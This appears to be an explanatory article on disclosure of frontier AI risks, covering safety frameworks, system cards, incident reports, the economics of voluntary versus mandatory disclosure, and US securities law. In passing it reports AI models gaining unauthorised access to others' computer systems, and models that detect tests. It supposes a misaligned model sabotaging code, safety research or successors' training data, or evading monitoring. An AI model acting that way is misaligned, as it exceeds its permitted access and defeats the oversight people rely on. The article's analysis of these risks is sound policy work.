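# Mandatory and voluntary disclosure of frontier AI risks to the public

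## What AI developers can disclose, to whom, and under what duty

The companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for dangerous abilities, and much of what anyone knows about the dangers comes from those tests. Disclosure of frontier AI risks means sharing that knowledge with the public, investors or a government. Disclosure is mandatory when a law requires it and punishes silence or false statements. All other disclosure is voluntary, including what a company publishes because it promised to. The policy dispute is over how much disclosure the law should require, given that several developers already publish a good deal.

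A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples from March 2025, though newer models have since overtaken both. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and most have set a threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in the US state laws. The state laws also classify a frontier developer (a company that trains such a model) as "large" if its annual revenue is above $500 million. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, while test results are available only once the model exists, and effects on society only after release. The danger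 at issue is catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage, though each law sets its own thresholds for harm.

A developer knows things about its model's dangers that outsiders cannot easily find out. It has the model before release, can run it without safety filters, and keeps logs of what the model did in training and in the company's own work. Outsiders typically get only the finished product, and Bommasani and colleagues note that its terms of service often forbid safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such research. Published accounts also leave things out. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) opens with a notice that an internal version has more detail on proprietary matters, information that could help attackers, and analyses still in progress.

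Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but even they do not fully understand them. There is evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, and when they do, the tests may understate the danger. A developer's disclosures can therefore repeat its own mistakes about the risks.

### Four kinds of document

A **safety framework** is a developer's published account of how it will test for catastrophic risks and what it will do at set danger levels. For example, the central table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs thresholds with responses. One threshold is a model that can significantly help someone with a basic technical degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. The planned response includes automatic filters on the model's answers, vetting of users who need an exemption, payments to people who find ways around the filters,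 and security controls. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also sets thresholds and responses for three areas of capability, including biological and chemical capabilities.

A developer publishes a **system card** with a particular model. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes a disclosure law under which the card would summarise the tests, the results and the safeguards, and the developer would update it whenever it substantially revised the model. The state laws call a similar document a "transparency report". In the April 2025 card for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and that it expected models to reach that point soon.

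An **incident report** is an account of a harmful or unauthorised event involving a model. For example, Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The designers of a reporting system must decide which events count, what the report must contain, who must file it and who receives it. Bommasani and colleagues propose starting with a narrow list of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have buried serious reports under trivial ones.

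The newest kind is the **assessment of models used only inside the company**. Developers increasingly use their best models for AI research, sometimes long before release, and a document published only at release will miss this. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a misaligned or compromised model used this way could insert vulnerabilities into code, distort safety research or poison the training data of its successors. They propose that developers disclose, among other things, how long such models run without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an assessment. It argues through a chain of numbered claims that catastrophic harm from the company's internal use of its models is likely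 to be mitigated, and it describes the monitoring of that use and the review required before internal deployment.

### Compulsion, audience and verification

Arguments about "transparency" often conflate whether a disclosure is required, who receives it, and whether anyone checks it. These vary independently. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, but the summaries go to the state, not the public. Anthropic wrote the first version of its scaling policy when no law required it to, and anyone can read it.

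Bommasani and colleagues lean towards disclosure to the public, arguing that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice technological harm and that governments have few staff to look for it. But publishing the details of a safeguard may help people evade it. Charnock and colleagues add two less obvious worries, that a misaligned model could use the same information and that news of one company moving much of its computing power to internal research could push its rivals to do the same. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive remainder to regulators or to outside experts under confidentiality agreements. Kolt and Brass, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, likewise recommend "differential disclosure", and suggest removing the developer's name from some damaging reports. Sharing information this way is sensible, but it requires the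 public to trust that someone competent is reading the confidential part.

Checking is currently the weakest of the three. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's risk reports as valuable but still largely dependent on self-reporting. Anthropic's policy automatically requires a full outside review only if a report covers models that have crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's own governance structure, can also require a review of all or part of a report, but that review may be private. Anthropic concedes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews and calls the practice an experiment.

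Outside reviewers have found problems in AI developers' safety work. Charnock and colleagues report that a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR also questioned the methodology of one of Anthropic's risk reports, while agreeing that the risk was low. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have seen its conclusion but not the doubts about how the company reached it.

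Under Anthropic's 2025 proposal, developers would certify their own compliance. But by late 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for legislation that would require independent testing and give evaluators employee-like access, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

### From free choice to statute

Disclosure duties range from none, where a company may choose to stay silent, to those that carry a fine for silence, with several kinds in between. Some companies disclose risks voluntarily. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI said it disclosed this because it believed in being transparent with the public and with security specialists.

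A public pledge binds a company a little more, since others can hold it to its words. Of the 12 developers that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers, three commit to continuing public disclosure of their risk assessments. A company can also rewrite its pledge. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its revisions, and the July 2026 version was the ninth in under three years. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra came near the critical threshold. Companies have reason to revise their pledges, because tests become outdated quickly, but a pledge they can change at will gives outsiders limited assurance about next year.

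Regulators issue official guidance on what they think companies should disclose. Ignoring guidance does not in itself break a rule, though the regulator may apply existing law in light of it. A code of practice is more detailed, and industry usually helps write it. Companies choose whether to sign, and in the European Union signing is one way to show compliance with a duty that binds them anyway. Pledges, guidance, standards and codes are together called soft law, meaning norms that set expectations but are not directly enforceable. Statutes with penalties are the most binding form of disclosure rule.

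One company can have both legal duties and voluntary commitments, so it matters which document contains a promise. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its duties under California law and the European code, and kept the practices that go beyond legal requirements in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic divides its documents in a similar way. Its scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense and leaves the statutory definitions to compliance documents. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by thezvi, objects that Anthropic's compliance document is the weaker of the two and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, authorities may be unable to enforce the promises that readers find most reassuring.

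In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including by statute. Bommasani and colleagues explain that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not undue. Test results fit that description better than an opinion on whether the model is safe.

### Liability for voluntary statements

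Laws against deceiving consumers or investors apply to voluntary statements, so a company with no duty to disclose a risk can still be liable for making false statements about it. Tobacco manufacturers, for example, publicly stressed uncertainty about the harm of smoking even though their own research had confirmed it. The lawsuits that followed ended in a 1998 settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general. Bommasani and colleagues put the payments over its first 25 years at between $200 billion and $240 billion. Energy companies later faced suits over their public statements on climate change.

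The general law leaves some doubt about whether a particular sentence in an AI developer's safety framework is a statement of fact, a forecast or an aspiration. Anthropic therefore proposed in 2025 that the law should explicitly prohibit developers from lying about compliance with their own published frameworks, partly so that existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who report the lie.

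Such liability falls on the company that speaks, so where silence is lawful, a company can reduce its risk by saying less or speaking vaguely. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", which makes them difficult to breach or sue over. Kolt and Brass suggest combining protection from liability that arises out of good-faith reporting with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

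### What disclosure is for

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would, among other things, have made developers' safety practices visible. He asked three scholars to help the state find another approach, and they and their colleagues published the California report in June 2025. The report does not endorse a particular bill. Its motto is "trust but verify", and it treats transparency as a means to other ends.

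The most familiar purpose of disclosure is to inform users, so that people can choose a safer product and firms that build on a model can add the safeguards it lacks. This gives only limited protection against catastrophic risks because, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, individuals cannot opt out of effects on society as a whole. Someone who declines to use a chatbot is just as exposed to a pandemic that another person caused with its help.

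Developers also disclose risks to investors, who have money at stake. TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja* reports that Anthropic's filing for its planned share offering has about 100 pages of risks and discloses that four of its models had broken into other parties' systems. If such disclosures lower what investors will pay, the developer has a financial reason to avoid further incidents.

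Lawmakers, by contrast, need the information to decide whether to regulate further. They may have to act before there is much evidence of harm, or wait for the evidence and find that it is too late. Disclosure gives them more information for making that choice.

Finally, disclosure can discipline the developer. A company that must describe its safeguards may improve them first, and rivals, employees and journalists can then compare what it does with what it said. The number of users who read the disclosure does not determine whether this works, so evidence that a disclosure rule serves one of these purposes is weak evidence that it serves the others.

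The California Report on Frontier AI Policy argues that developers should disclose more, partly because so little was public. It cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on what they disclosed. The average score was 31% for safeguards against risk and 15% for the effects of models in use. The report also argues that more disclosure would cost companies little, since they already produce much of the information for themselves. The rest of the argument draws on historical cases such as ExxonMobil, whose researchers forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative.

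These histories are convincing evidence of the harm that concealment can do, but weaker evidence that a duty to disclose would have prevented it. The United States required a warning on cigarette packets from 1966, but the companies successfully lobbied to keep it to a single line. The report's success stories (pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts) mostly concern rules about what companies may make or sell, so they provide little evidence about the effect of publication alone.

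Some scholars go further and warn of "transparency washing", the pursuit of disclosure in place of any substantive change. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency does not guarantee accountability or redress, but reply that public documents at least give journalists, researchers and civil society something to work with. They also want governments to plan in advance how they will analyse the disclosures and base decisions on them. Whether disclosure leads to substantive change seems to depend on that plan. If no agency has the staff to read the documents or the power to act on them, the critics are probably right.

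## Why a company discloses or stays silent when nobody compels it

AI developers publish much that no law requires, which economists can explain by how buyers interpret silence. If buyers treat a company's silence as a sign of bad news, almost every company gains by disclosing, and a disclosure law adds nothing. This result is called unravelling, because the companies with the best news disclose first, which makes silence look worse and leads those with the next best news to follow. The result holds only under certain conditions, and some of the most important ones fail for catastrophic risk.

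### Why silence can look like bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a single seller who deals with the buyer only once, which is when a seller has the most to gain by misleading people. The seller knows how good the product is and can say as much or as little as he likes, but he cannot lie, because buyers can check any claim afterwards at no cost.

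Suppose a seller has a box that could hold anywhere from zero to 100 apples. If he says it holds at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Because buyers assume the worst that fits his words, his best policy is to tell the whole truth. Grossman thought this result was fairly obvious when sellers can enter the market freely, since a good seller will always want to stand out from the bad ones, but he was surprised that it also holds for a monopolist.

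Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds to the salesman with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything. This works only if the buyer can tell when the salesman has withheld something, which Milgrom acknowledged was an extreme assumption.

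### A worked example

In a hypothetical market, many companies sell similar products whose safety is spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each company knows how safe its own product is, while buyers know only the range. Buyers pay a price equal to the safety they expect, so a company that proves a safety of 70 receives 70. Buyers can't tell silent companies apart, so each silent company receives a price equal to the group's average safety.

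If every company stays silent, the price is 50, so every company worth more than 50 gains by disclosing. Once those companies disclose, the silent group ranges from 0 to 50 and its average is 25, so the companies between 25 and 50 disclose too. The average falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, until only the company worth 0 has no reason to disclose.

If disclosure costs c, a company at the cut-off, t, earns the same whether it discloses or stays silent. It earns t − c if it discloses and t/2, the average safety of companies between 0 and t, if it stays silent, so t = 2c. If c is 10, companies with a safety below 20 stay silent, and buyers pay them 10.

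This partial silence does not by itself justify a law. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, cites Boyan Jovanovic's 1982 result that if cost is the only reason for silence, a mandate produces more disclosure than is worth paying for. In the example, a mandate would make the bottom fifth of companies spend 10 each to tell buyers what they had already worked out on average.

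### When the harm falls on other people

Suppose now that buyers care about only a share, s, of the safety at stake, because most of the harm from an accident would fall on strangers. A company that proves a safety of x then receives only s times x. A company at the cut-off, t, does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so st − c = st/2, which gives t = 2c/s. With c at 10 and s at 0.2, the cut-off is 100. Nobody discloses, because even the safest company would receive 20 and spend 10 on disclosure, leaving it with the same 10 it would get by staying silent.

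The buyers here are not naive. They interpret silence correctly, but better information about safety is worth little to them.

A hospital that pays for access to an AI model wants accurate answers and confidentiality for its patients. It would bear only a small part of the harm if someone else used the same model to make a pathogen. Most of the harm from such a catastrophe would fall on people who are not customers and so cannot withhold purchases from a developer that stays silent. This is a reason for mandatory disclosure even if buyers are careful and well informed.

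This reason is incomplete, though, because most strangers can do little by themselves. Publication helps them only through people who can act on the information, such as officials who prepare for an outbreak or engineers who patch vulnerable software.

A developer may also care what people other than its customers think, such as employees, regulators and investors. Their reactions raise the effective value of s. But these people give the developer a reason to disclose only if they care about harm to strangers or expect the developer to pay for that harm.

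### When the audience cannot interpret silence

Buyers can infer bad news from a company's silence only if they know the company has information to disclose. A silent company may be hiding a bad test result, or it may never have run the test, so a company with bad results can stay silent and pass for one that never tested. Economists usually credit this point to Ronald Dye (1985). *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) relies on the same mechanism.

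This changes the example considerably, even when disclosure is free. Suppose half of the companies have tested their products and outsiders cannot tell which half. The silent group now contains all the untested companies, whose safety averages 50, and the tested companies that did badly. Tested companies now stay silent if their safety is below about 41. Even if nine companies in ten had tested, those that had tested and found a safety below about 24 would stay silent.

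The untested companies suffer from this too, since buyers value them at 41 when their average is 50. They would like to prove that they are hiding nothing. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor could not establish this but that a state might, because it can demand documents and take testimony under oath. Mandatory disclosure therefore has an advantage beyond any fine for silence. For frontier AI, a published safety framework partly solves the same problem. If a developer has promised to run a biology test before each release, outsiders know that a result should exist and can draw inferences if none is published.

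The claims must also be verifiable. A diamond seller can state a weight that buyers can check, as Grossman observes, but a doctor's claim to be the best in the world is not useful to patients because they cannot verify it. When buyers cannot verify quality, good sellers cannot distinguish themselves, and all sellers get the same price. Grossman's solution is a warranty. A seller who cannot prove that a car is well built can still promise to pay if it breaks down, and buyers can infer lower quality if he refuses.

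No AI developer could give a credible warranty against a catastrophe, because the damages might exceed everything the company owns. Having outside evaluators check safety claims is more realistic, but evaluators have their own incentives. Dranove and Jin point out that bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them, which gives the agencies a reason to rate generously. Competition between certifiers can make this worse, since sellers may shop around for the most lenient one. So it matters a good deal who selects an AI evaluator and who can dismiss it.

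Even honest and verifiable reports can leave readers only partly informed. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only some of the salesman's data, so the salesman reports the most favourable items, up to the number the buyer can take in. A skeptical buyer is not fooled, because he assumes the missing items are no better than the worst one he has seen, but he still does not learn what they are. A developer with 20 test results and readers who will remember three has the same incentive to put its best three in the summary, however long the full system card is.

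### Do people treat silence with suspicion?

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unravelling argument with a laboratory game. A sender held private information and could reveal or withhold it, and a receiver had to act on whatever the sender provided. Participants earned cash based on their own decisions, other people's decisions and chance. The researchers also asked participants what they believed, to separate mistaken beliefs from other reasons for an odd choice.

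The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas they would have revealed nearly everything if unravelling had worked. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback.

In the worked example, suppose that disclosure is free and every company has tested. Half of the buyers reason correctly, while the other half assume that a silent company is average and value it at 50. If the price is midway between the two groups' estimates, the trusting buyers raise the cut-off from 0 to about 33, which makes it profitable for about a third of the companies to stay silent.

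Playing a game for cash is quite different from reading a system card as a journalist, and professional readers are probably more suspicious than the average participant. The finding about feedback is more worrying for AI. People learn what silence means by repeatedly discovering what a company was hiding. Catastrophes are rare, and a developer's private test results may never come out, so the public will get few such lessons. A column on the experiment at VoxEU, a site for economic policy research, recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A public list of the developers that have not published a given document would be an inexpensive first step.

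### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

The unravelling argument assumes that a company already knows the risks of its models, but a company has to test to learn them. The most serious theoretical objection to mandatory disclosure is that a company may prefer not to test if it must publish whatever it finds.

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) presents the paradox that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. The simplest case is free testing. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers know that the seller could have tested and would have announced a good result. They treat silence as bad news, so the seller tests and publishes. When disclosure is mandatory and everyone obeys, buyers know that a silent seller has no results. They assume the product is average, so the seller isn't penalized for not testing.

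Polinsky and Shavell modeled companies with different testing costs and asked whether mandatory or voluntary disclosure leaves society better off. They found that a test is worth more to a company under voluntary disclosure, because the company can withhold a bad result or disclose a good one to avoid the suspicion that buyers attach to silence.

In the worked example, if half of the companies have tested, silence is worth about 41. A company that tests will disclose any result above 41 and stay silent otherwise, so on average it receives about 59. Testing therefore gains it about 17, and it will test if the test costs less than that. Under a mandate, an untested company receives 50. A tested company receives its true safety, which also averages 50, so it gains nothing from testing and does not test. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a test keeps some value under a mandate, because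 a company that knows its risk can choose a more profitable price, but that value is always lower than under voluntary disclosure.

More testing is not necessarily better for society if companies hide the bad results. A mandate makes better use of what companies know, because buyers see all of it and do not wrongly suspect companies that never tested. Voluntary disclosure leads companies to learn more, including good news they would otherwise never have discovered. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society, but they could not find a simple description of when each is. Their result shows that a mandate can backfire, but not that it usually will.

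Companies may also test too little in general. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that when demand is linear and disclosure is mandatory, a test is worth exactly half as much to the company as to society, because customers keep part of the benefit. They also construct a case in which companies test too much. Allowing companies to stay silent encourages them to test, but it also lets them keep bad results from the public.

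### Liability, and a duty to test

The objection depends on who pays for the harm. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, every company therefore takes the required care, none pays, and buyers still bear the harm, so the analysis is the same as with no liability.

Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was, changes the result. Buyers who know they will be fully compensated do not care how risky the product is, so requiring disclosure makes no difference. The company still has a reason to test, because it wants to know what it will owe. It builds that cost into the price, and the higher price of a riskier product deters some buyers.

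In theory, strict liability could achieve much of what a disclosure law would, provided that courts could trace the harm to a model and the developer could pay. But a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, which would pay nothing for damage beyond its total assets. Compensation after the event is also a poor substitute for precautions. Polinsky and Shavell note that even under strict liability, a company might want to publish bad news so that its customers take care. People who are not customers can also take precautions against AI risks, but a developer has less to gain from warning them.

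The more direct answer to the objection is to require testing as well as publication. Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could perfectly control what companies find out, it should require them to disclose it, because the mandate could no longer discourage testing. Real regulators know too little to control testing that completely. US rules required bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test flame resistance for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and did not have to test whether the smoke was toxic.

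A model's dangerous abilities may show up only when skilled testers work hard to bring them out, and a model, unlike a bicycle brake, may behave differently when it detects a test. A developer could run every test on a regulator's list with little effort and publish reassuring results. A duty to test would therefore have to cover the quality of the testing, including how long testers had and whether they could switch off the model's safety filters. Alternatively, the law could give the work to outsiders with enough access to do it properly, which is what Anthropic's chief executive has asked for.

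### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

Polinsky and Shavell's case against a mandate assumes that only buyers suffer the harm, and it is much weaker without that assumption. Firms test more under voluntary disclosure because buyers pay more for proven safety. If buyers care about only a fifth of the safety at stake, the gain from testing in the worked example falls from about 17 to about 3. The incentive to test is then small even without a mandate, so a mandate can't reduce it by much.

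Developers have other reasons to test for catastrophic risks. They need the results to decide which safeguards to build, they use the models in their own work, and several have publicly promised to run the tests. A disclosure mandate could still discourage testing if publishing a bad result led to lawsuits or delayed a release. The effect would probably be greatest for exploratory tests of dangers that nobody outside the company has thought to ask about. Companies are less likely to drop standard tests, because people would notice.

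Dranove and Jin list eight conditions behind the unravelling argument, and frontier AI satisfies few of them. Developers have incomplete knowledge of their own models, and publication can do harm by exposing trade secrets or helping attackers. Dranove and Jin also cite work showing that a seller with good results may keep quiet for fear of having to publish worse ones in future. A developer whose models grow more capable with each release has good reason to share that fear.

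The theory also assumes that quality runs along a single scale, but a model can be harmless in biology and dangerous in hacking. Some dangers are also selling points. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, it warned the public but also told customers that the model was very capable. Announcements like this are weak evidence that the market punishes silence. Admissions of accidents or faulty safeguards are better evidence, because they are much less likely to attract customers.

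Finally, the theory assumes that buyers know how safe the available products are as a group, even if they cannot tell them apart. Nobody knows this about frontier models. One company's bad news can therefore damage the whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this effect to explain why no cigarette manufacturer wanted to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. If a developer reported that its model could evade monitoring, customers and legislators would reasonably wonder whether its rivals' models could too.

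Grossman's theorem leaves little room for disclosure laws, but he did see a use for them where a product has so many possible defects that buyers do not know what to ask. Frontier AI fits that description well, since few outsiders would have thought to ask how long a model runs without human steering inside the company that built it. But Grossman also expected that under broad disclosure duties, buyers would sue after any accident and claim that the seller had left something out. Sellers would protect themselves by publishing so much that the important facts would be hard to find. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, a study of disclosure to capital markets, conclude that lawsuits over concealed bad news can also crowd out good news, but that stricter law may still improve the flow of information.

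Grossman told readers to treat his policy conclusion with "extreme caution" because the theorem fails once disclosure is costly. His two observations leave legislators with an awkward choice between requiring a short list of facts and imposing a general duty to reveal every serious risk. A short list is easy to read and enforce, but it will miss dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A general duty would cover those dangers but produce documents that few people can use.

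## Company reports to investors: the US securities laws

US securities law requires companies to publish specific facts and also imposes a broader duty based on what matters to investors. It is the best-known mandatory disclosure regime, and it has applied in full to Anthropic since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. But Congress wrote it to protect investors, not people whom companies might harm.

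### The Acts of 1933 and 1934

Before 1933, the states and the stock exchanges made most of the rules for selling shares. In 1911 Kansas passed a law that let an official block any offering he considered unfair, and most states followed with laws of their own. Promoters could avoid these laws by selling by mail from another state. The New York Stock Exchange made the companies it listed publish accounts, but many shares traded elsewhere. Congress intervened after the crash of 1929.

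The Securities Act of 1933 covers the sale of new shares to the public. The company must first file a registration statement describing its business, finances, managers and risks, and give buyers its main part, the prospectus. Unlike the Kansas official, the federal government does not judge whether the shares are a good investment, so a company can sell shares in a hopeless venture if it describes it truthfully. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and required companies listed on an exchange to keep reporting after the sale.

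A company going public usually files its registration statement on Form S-1. It can send the SEC a confidential draft first, but it must publish the statement and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, so outsiders had 24 days to read it before trading began.

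After that, a listed company files regular reports, annually on Form 10-K and quarterly on Form 10-Q. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) calls these regular reports one of the few proven systems for assessing corporate risk at scale. The company also files an 8-K within four business days of certain events. Some events, such as a bankruptcy, always require an 8-K, while others require one only if the company judges them important enough.

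An independent auditor must check the annual accounts. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up a board to inspect auditors and made chief executives personally certify their companies' reports. The company still pays its own auditor, so auditors face some of the same mixed incentives as bond-rating agencies. Audits cover the financial statements and not the pages on risk, so an auditor who approves an AI developer's accounts does not vouch for what the developer tells investors about its models.

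### What counts as material, and who can sue

Much of the law depends on materiality. In *TSC v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court called a fact material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a company that had denied merger talks while it was holding them. The Court said that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Even a small chance that a company will lose its only factory may therefore be material.

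Companies do not have to publish every material fact as soon as they learn it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the SEC rule against misleading statements. A company must disclose a material fact when a form requires it, or when leaving it out would make the company's other statements misleading.

Liability is strictest when a company first sells shares. If the registration statement contains a material falsehood, buyers can sue the company without proving that it was dishonest or even careless. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly. For later reports, investors usually must prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Private companies are also liable for fraud, but they do not have to file regular reports.

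### How a bug at Google became public

In March 2018, Google found a software bug that had exposed private profile data on its social network, Google+, since 2015. The bug may have affected up to 500,000 accounts. Google fixed it, found no evidence that anyone had misused the data, and did not disclose the bug. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would probably attract regulators' attention.

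No item on Form 8-K specifically required Google's parent company, Alphabet, to announce a bug like this. Companies must state in their quarterly reports whether their risk factors have changed materially since the last annual report, and Alphabet stated in its next two, in April and July, that they had not. Its annual report had warned that privacy flaws could hurt the business, but investors had no way of knowing that Google had since found one.

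The *Wall Street Journal* reported the bug in October, seven months after Google found it. Alphabet's shares fell over the following days, and shareholders sued. In 2021, a federal appeals court let the main claims proceed, reasoning that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has come true. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

A newspaper, not the mandatory system, produced the disclosure here, and the law imposed a cost on the company's silence six years later. The ruling still gives companies a strong reason to mention actual incidents in their risk sections, which matters for AI developers whose models have already caused incidents.

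### Did investors need a mandate?

Economists began testing the two Acts in the 1960s, and the first results were unfavourable. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), Stigler compared new share issues from the 1920s with issues from 1949 to 1955. Relative to the market, the average buyer did about as badly in both periods, so Stigler doubted that registration had helped. But returns varied much less among the later issues. Stigler suspected that the SEC had kept risky companies out of the market, but the smaller variation could also mean that buyers knew better what they were paying for.

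Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) looked at what companies published before the 1934 Act. Independent accountants already audited 94% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange, and about 62% disclosed their sales. Benston compared the share prices of companies that the Act forced to disclose sales with those of companies that already did, and found no meaningful benefit. These findings are evidence that large listed companies disclosed a lot voluntarily, as the unravelling argument predicts. They are weaker evidence about companies outside the exchange, which had fewer outsiders pressing them for accounts.

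Coffee replied in *Market Failure and the Economic Case for a Mandatory Disclosure System* (1984) that research on companies is a public good. An analyst who uncovers a fact cannot stop others from trading on it, so the market produces too little research. Rival analysts also waste money finding the same facts, which the company could publish at lower cost. Coffee also pointed out that managers' interests differ from shareholders'. For example, managers who plan to buy the company want a low share price, so they may hide good news.

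In *Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors* (1984), Easterbrook and Fischel gave arguments for and against mandatory disclosure. They thought that laws against fraud and sellers' own incentives would produce a good deal of disclosure without a mandate. But a company will publish too little, because its figures also help investors value its competitors and it cannot charge for that benefit. A common format also makes companies easier to compare. Easterbrook and Fischel weighed these advantages against the cost of compliance and the risk that established companies would use the rules to burden smaller competitors, and they found too little evidence to settle the question.

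The point about competitors applies well to AI. If one developer discovers that a standard safety technique has stopped working, its rivals and their customers need to know, but the developer gains little by telling them.

### Evidence from 1964 and 1999

Early studies lacked a good comparison group because the Acts covered all exchange-listed companies at once. Two later changes in the law provided better ones.

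In 1964, Congress extended the reporting rules to companies whose shares traded "over the counter" (through dealers rather than on an exchange) if they had more than $1 million in assets and at least 750 shareholders, later 500. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compares these companies with exchange-listed companies of similar size and valuation, which had been under the rules since 1934. Between the first proposal and the date the law took effect, shares in the most affected companies returned 11.5% to 22.1% more than the comparison group, depending on the method. These shares also gained about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply.

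These large effects suggest that shareholders valued the rules. But the law also regulated shareholder votes and made insiders report their trades, so the gains do not measure the effect of disclosure alone. Some of the gains may also have come at the expense of insiders who could no longer exploit other shareholders, and the researchers could not tell how much.

Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, studied the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic system that quoted prices for small companies' shares. Until 1999, companies could appear on it without reporting to the SEC. A new rule then required them to report or leave. About three-quarters of the non-reporting companies left, some 2,600, and many ended up in the less regulated "pink sheets" market. Shares in the companies that started to report became easier to trade. Companies that had reported all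 along also benefited, probably because the other companies on the Bulletin Board were now more trustworthy.

Both studies can be right, because reporting has fixed costs that may ruin a tiny company but barely affect a larger one. Leuz and Wysocki (2016) reviewed the field in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* and concluded that causal evidence was still scarce, especially on market-wide effects and on whether benefits exceed costs.

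A frontier developer worth over $1 trillion can afford to file reports, but it may prefer not to. It can avoid them by staying private, without shutting down or moving abroad.

### The proposal to govern AI through SEC filings

Strauss and colleagues want to use the existing system for AI. They propose SEC guidance on which AI risks are material, a new 8-K item for AI incidents, an annual section on how a company manages AI, and prosecution of false claims. Their proposal is based on the SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks. An AI incident would be an event that meaningfully affects the business, such as a model mispricing loans or a company losing access to another company's model that its product depends on.

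To show that current reports fall short, one study collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025, and used a language model to sort those with enough text by tone. Two-thirds were positive and about 18% negative. Most dealt with contracts and financial results, and safety rarely came up. This is only modest evidence of a gap, because companies use the 8-K mostly to report business events, most of the filers were small companies, and a filing's tone does not show whether the company withheld an incident.

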